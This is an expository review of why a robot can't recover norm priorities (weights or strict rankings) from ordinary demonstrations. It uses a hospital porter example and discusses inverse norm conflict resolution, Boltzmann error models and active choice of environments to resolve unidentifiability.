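# Why norm priorities are hard to identify from ordinary demonstrations

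## What a norm priority is and what a demonstration shows

A norm is a rule about what one must, may or must not do, such as returning the tray after a meal, waiting in line or keeping quiet in a library. Robots that work among people have to follow many norms. Engineers can program these in or build robots that learn them by watching people. In both cases the robot also needs norm priorities, because two norms that are each easy to follow can conflict. A norm priority specifies which one to follow when the robot can't follow both.

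For example, a hospital delivery robot might learn its job by watching a human porter. The porter follows two norms: giving way to patients in the corridor (norm A) and delivering samples to the laboratory on time (norm B). The robot's designers have already given it both norms, so it only has to learn which one takes priority. On most days the corridor is clear and the porter follows both, so the porter's behavior looks the same whichever norm the porter prioritizes. But one day the porter pushes past a patient, and the robot has to decide how to interpret this.

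### Norms and norm conflicts

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others do too. This demand separates a norm, such as standing in line to order, from a habit, such as putting milk in coffee, which many people do but nobody insists on. Demand also comes in degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and priorities come from these degrees, since breaking a strongly demanded norm has worse consequences than breaking a weakly demanded one.

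Malle and colleagues define a norm conflict as a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, express much the same idea in logical form, as two obligations that cannot both be met. Some conflicts can be seen in advance from the wording of the norms. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives the example of a duty to help your sister and a ban on helping her cook. The conflict between A and B can't be seen from their wording, because it arises only when a slow patient fills the corridor and the sample is nearly due. To observe it, a learner has to wait for that situation or create it.

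### Weights and strict rankings

A priority can take the form of weights, which are non-negative numbers for how much one unit of breach of each norm counts. The violation cost of an action is the extent to which it breaches each norm, multiplied by that norm's weight and summed over all the norms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pushing one patient aside counts 10 and each minute of lateness counts 1. A porter who makes no errors then waits if waiting would make the sample less than ten minutes late, and pushes past if it would make the sample more than ten minutes late. Doubling both weights changes none of these choices, because only the ratio between them matters.

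Kasenberg and Scheutz worked through a fuller case with a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. It had to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid interrupting people who are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and keep humans from injury (40,000). Faced with a puddle that would damage it, the robot waited three time steps for the water to evaporate. The penalty for waiting was 2.97, since each later step counts slightly less than the one before, compared with 200 for vacuuming at once. When there was broken glass on the floor, the robot vacuumed it up and took the damage, because the human had a one-in-eight chance of walking in and ignoring the glass for even one step would carry a penalty of at least 5,001. In a last scenario, the robot could warn the human, who was probably on the phone. The robot interrupted the call and left the glass where it was, because the expected penalty of about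 4 for interrupting plus 100 for leaving the glass there forever was still below 200.

The penalty of 100 came from the norm with the smallest weight, and it grew that large because the breach never ended. When norms are weighted, enough steps in breach of a minor norm can always outweigh a breach of a major one. Kasenberg and Scheutz discounted each step by a factor of 0.99. With a factor of 0.996, the same sum comes to about 254, and the robot would have vacuumed up the glass.

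A strict ranking does not allow this, because no amount of compliance with a lower norm outweighs any breach of a higher one. A porter who ranks A above B waits for the patient however late the sample gets. Such an ordering is called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) proposed a related format for self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules have an order of priority that may leave some pairs unranked. For example, a car that cannot stop in time for an obstacle crosses a double line to avoid it, because the rule against collisions ranks higher. If every rule is ranked above or below every other, the result is a strict ranking.

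Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, treats weighted and lexicographic schemes as special cases of one structure, in which weighted schemes give all rules the same rank and lexicographic schemes give each rule its own. Each rule also has a threshold below which all levels of risk count as equally acceptable. Without it, even a tiny reduction in collision risk would outweigh any gain in comfort, and lower-ranked rules would rarely affect the decision. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, give each rule both a weight and a priority level, and only rules on the same level trade off against each other. In their example, a shopping robot's owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one of them. The rule against stealing is on a higher level than the rule to get what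 the owner wants, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch, and it would steal nothing even if its owner wanted a hundred more items.

The choice between weights and a strict ranking affects which behavior a learner can explain. Suppose the robot sees the porter wait on a day when waiting makes the sample 4 minutes late, and push past on a day when waiting would have made it 12 minutes late. Weights can explain both days if one push is as bad as a delay of somewhere between 4 and 12 minutes. A strict ranking cannot, because the push makes no sense if A comes first and the wait makes no sense if B comes first. A learner that allows only rankings therefore has to treat one of the two days as a mistake. Part of what looks like error in the porter may come from the format that the robot's designers chose.

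Rankings can still be learned from data. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, describes a procedure that starts from an initial ranking of groups of rules, tries swapping each pair, and keeps the swap that most improves agreement with human-labeled preferences. A cautious variant swaps only neighbors in the ranking, for cases where the experts' initial order is mostly reliable. But the procedure relies on stated preferences, which are a different kind of data from a record of what a porter did in a corridor.

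### What the record contains

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and a demonstrator's actions in them. In the hospital, it would include who was in the corridor, how close the sample was to its deadline, and what the porter did. The best-known method for using such records is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behavior to infer what it is trying to achieve, expressed as a reward function (a score for outcomes). Here the reward is the negative of the violation cost, and since the robot already has the norms, it only has to infer their weights.

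Malle and colleagues doubt that plain inverse reinforcement learning can produce an agent competent with norms. An agent that learns only a score has no representation of norms, so it cannot recognize when two of them conflict. It also cannot tell actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community. Malle and colleagues recommend giving the agent an initial set of norms that it can update. The agent then has a representation of norms and can recognize conflicts between them, but it still cannot tell individual benefit from community benefit.

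A harder difficulty is that repeating the same kind of demonstration does not help identify a priority. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value for it. On a clear morning, a porter who puts patients first and a porter who puts samples first walk down the same corridor at the same speed and arrive on time. A thousand clear mornings rule out no more priorities than the first one did (the proof is given in the discussion of the view that the demonstrator must be watched in other situations).

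If the porter gives way on 99 days out of 100, that count mostly measures how often the two norms are compatible, not how much A matters. Malle and colleagues separate a norm's prevalence, meaning how widely people follow it, from the strength of the demand behind it, and they note that one can be high while the other is low. People may almost always keep a weakly demanded norm because doing so benefits them, and demand can stay strong after compliance has declined. Prevalence is some evidence of strength, but so are warnings and sanctions, which a record of the porter's movements alone leaves out.

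A learner can also mistake a result of circumstances for a norm. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), a simulated agent considered 68 candidate norms while watching three experienced agents harvest apples and clean a river under five actual norms. The learner sometimes wrongly concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. By the end of the episode, the learner had picked up most of the five real norms, but only about a third of the norms it had accepted were real, partly because many candidates overlapped logically.

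### Reading the push

The push is the first entry in the porter's record that might say something about priority, and at least four explanations fit it.

The push may have been a trade-off. In that case, the sample was urgent, and the porter saw the patient, knew the norm and broke it on purpose to keep something that mattered more. Censi and colleagues design their rules with such cases in mind, which is why their speed rule measures how long the car exceeds the limit, not just whether it does. A robot that reads the push as a trade-off will push past patients when it carries an urgent sample and wait when the sample is routine. However, the porter may also have gained something other than punctual delivery. A porter whose shift ends in five minutes has another reason to hurry, and a robot that attributes the whole push to the sample will overrate B.

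The porter may instead have come round a blind corner and not seen the patient. This is an error, a breach with a systematic cause other than priorities, and the robot should still give way and perhaps slow down at that corner. Bad planning also causes errors. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that starts to overtake a long truck, breaks no rule within the stretch of road it has planned for, and then reaches a no-overtaking sign before it can get back into its lane. Similarly, a porter who sets off late with a wide trolley can end up where every remaining option breaches a norm. The porter's final choice is then a real trade-off, but poor planning caused the conflict, so the robot should learn to leave earlier.

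The push may also have been noise, meaning a lapse with no pattern behind it. If so, the robot should leave its estimate of the priorities roughly unchanged and keep giving way. Noise and error look alike on a single day, but over many days the blind corner will cause more pushes in the same place, while lapses will be scattered. Learners usually account for noise with a formula such as the Boltzmann model, which assumes that demonstrators sometimes choose worse actions, but less often than better ones.

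The remaining possibility is that the porter broke no norm that applied to him. Perhaps A has an exception in the corridor outside the emergency department, where staff carrying samples have right of way. Such exceptions are probably common. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. If A has this exception, the robot should push through in that corridor even with a routine sample, and give way everywhere else. Alternatively, the porter may not hold A at all. A robot that copies him would then stop giving way to patients anywhere, and the hospital would do better to have it learn from someone else.

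Other people's reactions help show whether a norm exists. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, recruited 200 people online and gave them short stories about someone who leaves a tray on the table or drops paper in the street. About fifty people per story judged how likely the norm was, given what happened. The breach lowered their belief that the norm existed, and a bystander's objection raised it again. So if a nurse scolds the porter, the robot has reason to think that A is in force in the hospital. The robot learns much less about why the porter broke it, since a nurse who hadn't heard about the urgent sample would scold him too.

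Without such reactions, the readings are easy to confuse. In Oldenburg and Tan's experiment, one norm required a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. The learner mistook a norm that was hard to keep for one that did not exist, and after 300 steps its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4.

The harm from misreading a demonstration depends on which mistake the robot makes. A robot that mistakes an accident at a blind corner for a deliberate trade-off will push patients aside on purpose, while one that mistakes an urgent trade-off for an accident will wait behind a slow walker as the sample spoils. Neither mistake shows when the corridors are clear, because both robots behave well then.

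There are four views on how to recover the priorities. The simplest is to fit them to observed behavior by choosing the weights that best explain the porter's whole record, including the pushes. Another is to watch the porter in other situations, such as crowded corridors and tight deadlines, where A and B diverge. A third is to give people constructed dilemmas and record which norm they give up. Finally, some hold that the learner must first model how the porter falls short, because otherwise it will treat his mistakes as evidence of his priorities.

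These views differ on whether behavior alone can separate a porter's priorities from his flawed planning, whether violations are mostly choices or mistakes, and whether people who say they would wait for the patient actually do.

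## The view that priorities can be fitted to observed behavior

Supporters of fitting weights to the porter's record can accept that most of his days are uninformative. They expect the few days when norms conflict to provide enough evidence, and they want a program to extract it without anyone questioning the porter.

### Why start from behavior

The main argument is that behavior has consequences. A porter who pushes past a patient risks hurting someone and getting a scolding, and a porter who waits risks a spoiled sample. His choice is some evidence of which risk he minds more. He risks nothing when he answers a question about an imaginary corridor, so he can give whichever answer sounds better. He may also have a settled habit of giving way in some cases and not in others that he can't put into words.

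There is also a practical argument for learning norms from behavior. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, points out that people may have too many norms for engineers to program in, and that norms differ between cultures and change over time. A robot that learns from the behavior of people around it can pick up the local norms. Kasenberg adds that conflicts between norms make this harder, because the robot must also learn which norms take priority, and because the behavior it observes may be a compromise between incompatible principles.

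Like Malle and colleagues, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, object that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning hides such conflicts in a single score. They keep each norm as a separate statement and learn only its weight. A hospital manager could then see that the robot treats one push as equal to four minutes of delay, and object. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, argue similarly for weights on logical formulas, since each weight shows how much a part of the task or a moment in time matters. In their method, a behavior that violates the task's specification can never score higher than one that satisfies it, whatever the weights.

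Explicit norms can also refer to the past, which a standard reward function can't do unless the robot's current state includes the relevant history. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested this with a simulated care robot that had to give care if and only if the patient's latest signal was consent. The patient gave or withdrew consent only occasionally, and between signals nothing in the robot's current state showed which had come last. In each of 500 trials, a standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. The behavior it learned was wrong on 30% to 70% of steps, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin.

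The designers could have fixed this by storing the latest signal. Kasenberg and colleagues agree but reply that designers can't know what to store before they know the norm. That reply is strong when the robot has to discover the norms, but weaker for the hospital robot, which already has its norms and needs only their priorities. The better reasons to keep the hospital robot's norms explicit are that people can read the weights and that the robot can apply them in a building it has never seen.

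### How the algorithm works

In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz turned this view into an algorithm called inverse norm conflict resolution. Their earlier planner, used for the vacuum-cleaning robot, produces behavior from a set of norms and their weights. The new algorithm infers the weights from the norms and observed behavior.

The program starts with a model of the environment, which lists the possible situations, the available actions and the probability of each result. It also starts with a list of norms written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things unfold over time. The language includes operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Norm A is written as "always, not pushing a patient", while a rule to keep a sample cool until it reaches the laboratory would use "until". Some norms depend on what happened earlier, so the program adds to each situation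 a short record of each norm's current status.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's program measures how badly a course of behavior breaches a norm by the smallest number of time steps that must be left out for the rest to satisfy the norm. If the porter's sample is late only at steps 6, 7 and 8, leaving out those three steps is enough, so the breach is 3. With the vacuum robot's discount factor, step t counts as 0.99^t, which reduces the breach to about 2.8. The violation cost is again the weighted sum of the breaches over all norms.

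This measure makes the badness of a breach depend mainly on how long it lasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this is probably not true of real moral norms, though they expect their approach to work with other measures. In the corridor, a push that knocks a patient over may last no longer than one that brushes a sleeve, and the program would treat them as equally bad.

The weights must sum to one. This doesn't exclude any set of priorities, because only the ratios between the weights matter. The weights invented for the porter, 10 for a push and 1 for a minute of lateness, become about 0.91 and 0.09.

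The program then summarizes the record as an "observed policy", which assigns equal probability, in each recorded situation, to every action the demonstrator took there at least once. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, so anything he did must have been permissible. Situations that never occur in the record add nothing to the misfit.

To compare this summary with a candidate set of weights, the program predicts what someone with those weights would do. It calculates the expected violation cost after each action, assuming the best possible behavior from then on. It then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × expected cost), which is the Boltzmann model. With a large β, the predicted behavior is almost free of errors. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose this formula for mathematical convenience, because its probabilities change smoothly with the weights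 and never reach zero. They did not offer it as an account of how people go wrong, although those who think the demonstrator's failings must be modeled use it that way.

The misfit between the two policies is their relative entropy. If P(a) is the observed probability of an action and Q(a) is the predicted one, the misfit in a situation is the sum of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)) over all actions. It is zero when the policies agree. If the demonstrator always waits, the misfit is about 0.1 when the model gives waiting a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when the model gives it 0.1. The misfit grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The program adds up the misfits over the situations an agent following the observed policy would expect to pass through, again discounting later ones.

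Finally, the program uses projected gradient descent to search for the weights with the smallest total misfit. It starts from some set of weights and repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that reduces the misfit fastest. It finds that direction by comparing, for each norm, the breaches that follow from the observed actions with those that follow from the predicted ones. If the demonstrator breaches A less than the model predicts, the weight on A goes up. After each change, the program moves to the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and sum to one (the projection). The calculation ignores that new weights would also change the agent's later behavior, but Kasenberg and Scheutz found that it worked well in practice.

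### The grid experiment

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm in a simulated three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. The top-left corner is a good cell, where the agent should spend as much time as possible, and the cell between the two corners is a bad cell, which it should avoid. The agent can move north, south, east or west. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is.

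The norms are "always be in the good cell" and "never be in the bad cell". They conflict from the start, because the agent begins outside the good cell and the shortest route there leads through the bad one. The agent's route depends on the ratio of the bad-cell norm's weight to the good-cell norm's weight. If this ratio is below about 1.82, the agent goes through the bad cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5, it goes around through the center cell, where a failed move can land it in the bad cell. Between 9.5 and 14, it takes the longer route along the right-hand side.

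Above a ratio of 14, the agent avoids the good cell altogether because it is next to the bad one. An agent that stays in the good cell by pressing against the outer wall slips into the bad cell on about one step in fifteen. It therefore spends roughly one step in the bad cell for every 14 in the good one, so beyond that ratio the good cell is no longer worth the risk.

For each of these four regimes, Kasenberg and Scheutz picked one pair of weights and used their own planner to generate ten episodes of ten steps each. They also gave the learner two distraction norms that the demonstrator did not hold, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell". The table shows the results, with the good-cell norm's weight first in each pair.

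| Demonstrator's behavior | Ratios that produce it | Actual weights | Actual ratio | Recovered weights | Recovered ratio | Weight on distraction norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the bad cell | below 1.82 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0.5 | none |
| Goes through the center | 1.82 to 9.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 3 | 0.324, 0.673 | 2.1 | 0.002 on "never good" |
| Goes along the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 0.08, 0.92 | 11.5 | 0.082, 0.898 | 11.0 | 0.019 on "always bad" |
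| Gives up on the good cell | above 14 | 0.06, 0.94 | 15.7 | 0, 0.934 | no weight on good cell | 0.066 on "never good" |

In the three regimes where the demonstrator heads for the good cell, the recovered ratio fell in the right range and the distraction norms got almost no weight. The learned agent also chose the same action as the demonstrator in every cell, including one in the regime with the direct route where the learner had never seen the demonstrator act.

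The recovered weights were less accurate. For the direct route, the recovered ratio was half the actual one. Kasenberg and Scheutz expected such errors, because different weights can produce the same path. Suppose a detour adds m steps outside the good cell and avoids n steps in the bad one. The detour is better whenever the ratio is above m/n, which is 1.82 for the detour through the center. Ratios of 0.5 and 1 are both below this threshold, so they produce the same path, and repeating the demonstration cannot distinguish them. The record identifies only an interval, as the porter's two days did. Where the estimate falls within that interval depends on the program's settings and starting point.

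This matters for the claim that robots can use learned weights in new places, because the thresholds depend on the grid, not on the norms. In a grid with three bad cells in a row on the direct path and a detour that takes two extra steps, the threshold would be about 0.67 if moves never failed. The demonstrator, with a ratio of 1, would take the detour, while the agent that had learned a ratio of 0.5 would walk through all three bad cells. A robot that kept the whole interval of ratios, from 0 to 1.82, could at least detect that the demonstrator might choose either path. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that more varied demonstrations would give more accurate weights. The view that the demonstrator must be watched in other situations develops this idea.

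The error in the last regime is more serious. The demonstrator gave being in the good cell a weight of 0.06. The learner gave it none and put 0.066 on the opposite norm, staying out of the good cell. As a result, the learned agent acted wrongly in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too low, and they report better results with a higher β and smaller steps, though the program then takes longer. The recorded behavior may also have contributed to the error. A demonstrator who keeps well away from the bad cell also keeps away from the good cell beside it, so a norm against the good cell fits his behavior quite well. If the two cells were far apart, he would head for the good cell and the learned agent would avoid it.

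The experiment is a proof of concept. The demonstrator and the learner used the same norms, measure of norm violation and model of the grid, so the result shows only that the algorithm can roughly recover priorities from behavior its own planner produced, in four examples. The grid is also unusually informative because its norms conflict in every episode, while the porter's norms rarely conflict.

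### Slips, clear mornings and long lists of norms

The rule that every observed action is permissible works badly for people because they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that on 100 days the porter meets a slow patient, and waiting would make the sample 4 minutes late. With his weights of 10 and 1, the penalty is 4 for waiting and 10 for pushing past, so he waits on 99 days. On the other day he is distracted and pushes past. The observed policy therefore includes both actions, each with a probability of one half.

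The Boltzmann model gives two actions the same probability only if they have the same utility. So the misfit disappears only when one push counts exactly as much as 4 minutes of delay, and the estimate drops from any value above 4 to exactly 4. With β at 150, as in the grid experiment, the porter's true weights have a misfit of about 40 in this situation. The result would be the same if he had pushed on 99 days and waited on one.

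A robot using the new estimate would rate waiting and pushing equally in this situation. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner chooses at random between equally good actions, so the robot would push patients aside on half of such days, compared with the porter's one in a hundred. On days when waiting would make the sample 6 minutes late, the robot would always push, although the porter would wait. A fit that used the actual counts would rate a push as worse than 4 minutes of lateness, by an amount that depends on β.

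The grid experiment could not reveal this problem, because the planner never chose a worse action by mistake. The agent's moves failed 20% of the time, but the record listed the move it had chosen, and the learner's model already allowed for failures. Records of people rarely include the intended action. A camera in the corridor would show the porter bumping into the patient, but not whether he had meant to go round.

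The program also produces weights when the record contains no conflict. On a clear morning, the porter could walk on, dawdle and arrive a minute late, or push a patient who isn't in his way. He always walks on, which any positive weights would explain. But the Boltzmann model gives dawdling and pushing some probability, so the fit improves as the penalties for both increase. If one push and one minute each count as one unit of breach, the best fit is a weight of 0.5 on each norm, whatever the porter's priorities are. With β at 150, the fit improves so little that, from most starting weights, the program would stop almost where it began. Either way, the hospital would get a definite-looking answer that came from the program's settings.

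Another assumption is that the list of norms is complete. The program can only divide the weight among the norms it has, so the porter's hurry at the end of a shift would count toward punctual delivery. Kasenberg and Scheutz used the distraction norms to test whether the learner could ignore norms the demonstrator did not hold, but they did not test what happens when the list leaves out something the demonstrator cares about.

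However, the planner's running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step, it considers keeping or suspending every norm, so each additional norm doubles the number of combinations. Four norms have 16 combinations and twenty have more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz concluded that this made the method impractical for real systems. In their paper on the planner, they had suggested looking for shortcuts that pick out the norms likely to be relevant. That might work in a hospital corridor, since Malle and colleagues found that most of the norms people named belonged to a single scene. But a shortcut could leave out a norm that unexpectedly conflicts with the rest.

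Kasenberg and Scheutz also proposed that a robot could get more examples of norm conflict than daily life provides by posing new moral dilemmas to a person or another agent and learning from the response. Because the norms are in a logical language, the robot might generate imaginary worlds with "bizarre dynamics and properties" to bring out the norms behind the answers. This would take the method well beyond observed behavior and closer to the view that people should be asked about constructed dilemmas.

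Later researchers also learned weights or penalties from demonstrations, but changed other parts of the method. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, learned a penalty for breaking each constraint, with the reward for reaching the goal already known. At its best setting, their method almost never inferred a constraint that wasn't there, and penalties learned in one grid helped it learn faster in another. But every true penalty on their generated grids was 50, so the tests don't show whether the method can distinguish a major constraint from a minor one. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, addressed conflicting norms by giving more weight to constraints learned later. In an example from Deane and Ray's *Symplex* (2025), a simulated car first learns to stay on the road and then,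 from new demonstrations, to avoid a pothole, so it leaves the road to get round it. If it had learned about the pothole first, staying on the road would have carried the larger penalty, even if the drivers' priorities were the same. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, allowed for demonstrators with different priorities. Their program received 20 unlabeled paths across a grid, half from a demonstrator who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. It grouped the paths, fitted separate weights to each group and inferred which cells were off limits to both. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several harmless cells that neither demonstrator had visited.

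## The view that the demonstrator must be watched in other situations

A program that fits weights to the porter's record can use only the conflicts in that record. On another view, the learner needs new situations more than a longer record or a better program. It should watch the porter on a busier ward, or when he is carrying a sample that is nearly due, to see what he does when A and B conflict. The argument for this view starts with a short proof that priorities cannot be learned from ordinary days.

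### Why quiet days carry no information

An action's violation cost is the sum w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, with a weight w and a breach v for each norm. On a clear morning, walking straight to the laboratory breaches no norm, so every v is zero and the sum is zero whatever the weights are. If all the weights are positive, any action that breaches a norm has a sum above zero. A porter who makes no errors therefore walks straight on, whether he minds a push a thousand times as much as a minute's lateness or a thousandth as much. A porter with a strict ranking of the norms does the same.

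Every set of positive weights predicts the same behavior, so observing that behavior gives no evidence for one set over another. If a learner initially assigns a ratio of 10 twice the probability of a ratio of 2, it will still do so after observing a thousand clear mornings.

The proof requires an action that is certain to breach no norm, and some days only seem to offer one. For example, walking fast round a blind corner might carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of pushing a patient aside, while slowing down would make the sample a minute late. The porter can't be sure of keeping both norms, so his pace is evidence of how he weighs them. If he keeps walking fast, he can't weigh a push more heavily than 100 minutes of lateness. A learner that models these risks will find small conflicts on days that a simpler learner would treat as uninformative.

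The proof also assumes that the porter makes no errors. Under the Boltzmann model, even clear mornings are informative, because he makes worse slips less often. Suppose that for every 100 mornings on which he walks straight on, there are 10 on which he dawdles for a minute and one on which he pushes someone for no reason. The model measures how bad a slip is by the logarithm of how many times more often he walks straight on. That ratio is 10 for dawdling and 100 for pushing, and log 100 is twice log 10, so a push is as bad as two minutes of lateness. But this conclusion depends entirely on the model's assumption that rarer slips are worse. The porter may dawdle often because it is easy, and push rarely because the corridor is nearly empty.

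### How conflicts narrow the weights

When an error-free porter chooses one action over another in a conflict, the action he chose can't have the higher violation cost. Each such choice gives the learner one inequality on the weights.

Each patient the porter pushes past and makes wait counts as one unit of breach of A, and each minute of lateness counts as one unit of breach of B. On Monday, the porter could push past a patient but accepts being 5 minutes late instead. The weighted breach is 5w_B for the lateness and would have been w_A for the push, so w_A ≥ 5w_B. On Thursday, giving way would make the sample 20 minutes late, and he pushes past, so w_A ≤ 20w_B. The ratio of w_A to w_B therefore lies between 5 and 20. The weights of 10 and 1 used earlier fit, but so do 6 and 1, or 19 and 1. A hundred days on which the norms don't conflict add only that neither weight is negative, which the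 learner already knew.

A second Monday with a 5-minute delay gives the same inequality as the first. If the porter only ever faces delays of 5 and 20 minutes, the learner can only conclude that the ratio is between 5 and 20. Similarly, in Kasenberg and Scheutz's grid, every ratio below 1.82 produced the same route. To narrow the interval, the learner has to see the porter face a delay somewhere in between. A delay of 12.5 minutes cuts the interval in half whichever way he chooses, and four conflicts, each with a delay at the midpoint of the remaining interval, leave it less than one minute wide. If the delays instead fell at random between 5 and 20 minutes, the same precision would take about 30 conflicts on average, which at one conflict a month means two and a half years instead of four months.

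With more than two norms, the kind of conflict matters as well as its size. Suppose the porter must also keep quiet near sleeping patients (norm C), and the only way round a slow patient is a detour past the night ward, which always adds 3 minutes and wakes one sleeper. Every choice he makes there compares w_A with 3w_B + w_C, so the learner can't separate the weight on lateness from the weight on noise, however many of these choices it sees. It could separate them if it also watched him in a building with a quiet detour. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes the general point that what a learner can identify in an environment depends on how the feasible courses of action there differ, and that a single environment is often not enough.

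A learner also can't distinguish a strict ranking from a large enough weight using a finite number of choices. If the porter gave way every time, even when it made the sample an hour late, he might rank A strictly above B, or he might weight A over B by any ratio of 60 or more. Seeing him give way at longer delays would raise that minimum but wouldn't rule out weights. The learner can still refute strict rankings, as it can from Monday and Thursday together.

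The difference between a ranking and a large weight may not matter in a given hospital. If no sample there is ever more than four hours (240 minutes) late, a porter with a ratio above 240 always gives way to a patient, as a strict ranking would require. The difference does matter when the risk of a breach is small. A porter who ranks A strictly first would not accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of pushing a patient in order to save a minute. A porter with a ratio of 250 would, because that chance counts the same as a quarter of a minute's lateness.

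### Choosing which environments to watch

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much a learner could find out about an agent's reward if the learner chose the environments itself. An environment here means the possible situations, the available actions and the probabilities of what follows, without any reward. They assumed that the agent makes no errors and has the same reward in every environment.

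Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why a learner may fail to identify a reward. One is representational unidentifiability, which arises because different rewards can produce the same behavior in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, since only the units and the starting point differ. Behavior also cannot rule out that an agent is indifferent to everything, since such an agent might do anything. Amin and Singh consider this kind of ambiguity superficial. Doubling both of the porter's weights is just as harmless.

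Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to the same behavior in the environment the learner has watched but different behavior in another. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a cell y that lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. Another layout shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, so the learner can begin to compare the two rewards.

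For each environment, Amin and Singh find the set of all rewards under which the observed behavior would be optimal. Linear inequalities define this set, as they do for the porter's weights, and each new environment adds more inequalities. The rewards that fit all the observations lie where the sets overlap. The porter's interval from 5 to 20 is a one-dimensional example of this overlap. Earlier methods mostly accepted the set from one environment and picked a reward from it by a rule of thumb, whereas Amin and Singh try to shrink the set.

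In the first case, the learner can create any environment it likes. It starts by finding the agent's best and worst situations. To find the best, it pairs the situations and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. If the agent stays, the situation it stayed in is at least as good as the other. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each new environment halves the number of candidates. The learner finds the worst situation in the same way.

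Next, for every other situation, the learner offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst situation with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If the agent takes the gamble, the learner raises α, and if it stays, the learner lowers α. The value of α at which the agent switches shows where the situation lies on a scale from worst to best. The learner can run this search for all situations at the same time.

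The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the largest acceptable error on a scale from 0 to 1. For 1,000 situations and an error of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough: ten to find the best situation, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles. So few are enough partly because each environment involves hundreds of choices, and the learner sees how the agent would act in all of them. A porter walking down one corridor shows only what he does in the situations he meets. Amin and Singh accept that seeing an agent's full behavior and fully controlling the environment are both often unrealistic.

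They therefore also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed list of environments. The learner calculates how much of the remaining set of rewards each environment would rule out in the worst case, and picks the one that would rule out the most. Suppose the porter's ratio is known to lie between 5 and 20, and the robot can watch either a shift with a 6-minute conflict or one with a 12-minute conflict. The 6-minute conflict might shorten the interval by only 1, because the porter will probably give way. The 12-minute conflict shortens it by at least 7 whatever he does, so the robot should watch that shift.

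This rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one step ahead. It still comes close to the best possible plan because the more the learner has already ruled out, the less any given environment can add. If the best plan guarantees a certain reduction with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction using at most n × ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the set's initial size.

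Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 cells, in which the learner could only place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell's reward was more than 5, even for the best of many combinations of layout and settings. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's largest error was about 0.27. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97, almost enough to mistake a cell worth 1 for an empty one. The greedy learner reached 0.97 after 16 mazes and was still improving at 25, when the random methods had apparently stopped improving. It achieved this with a crude version of the rule that compared only ten randomly drawn mazes in each round.

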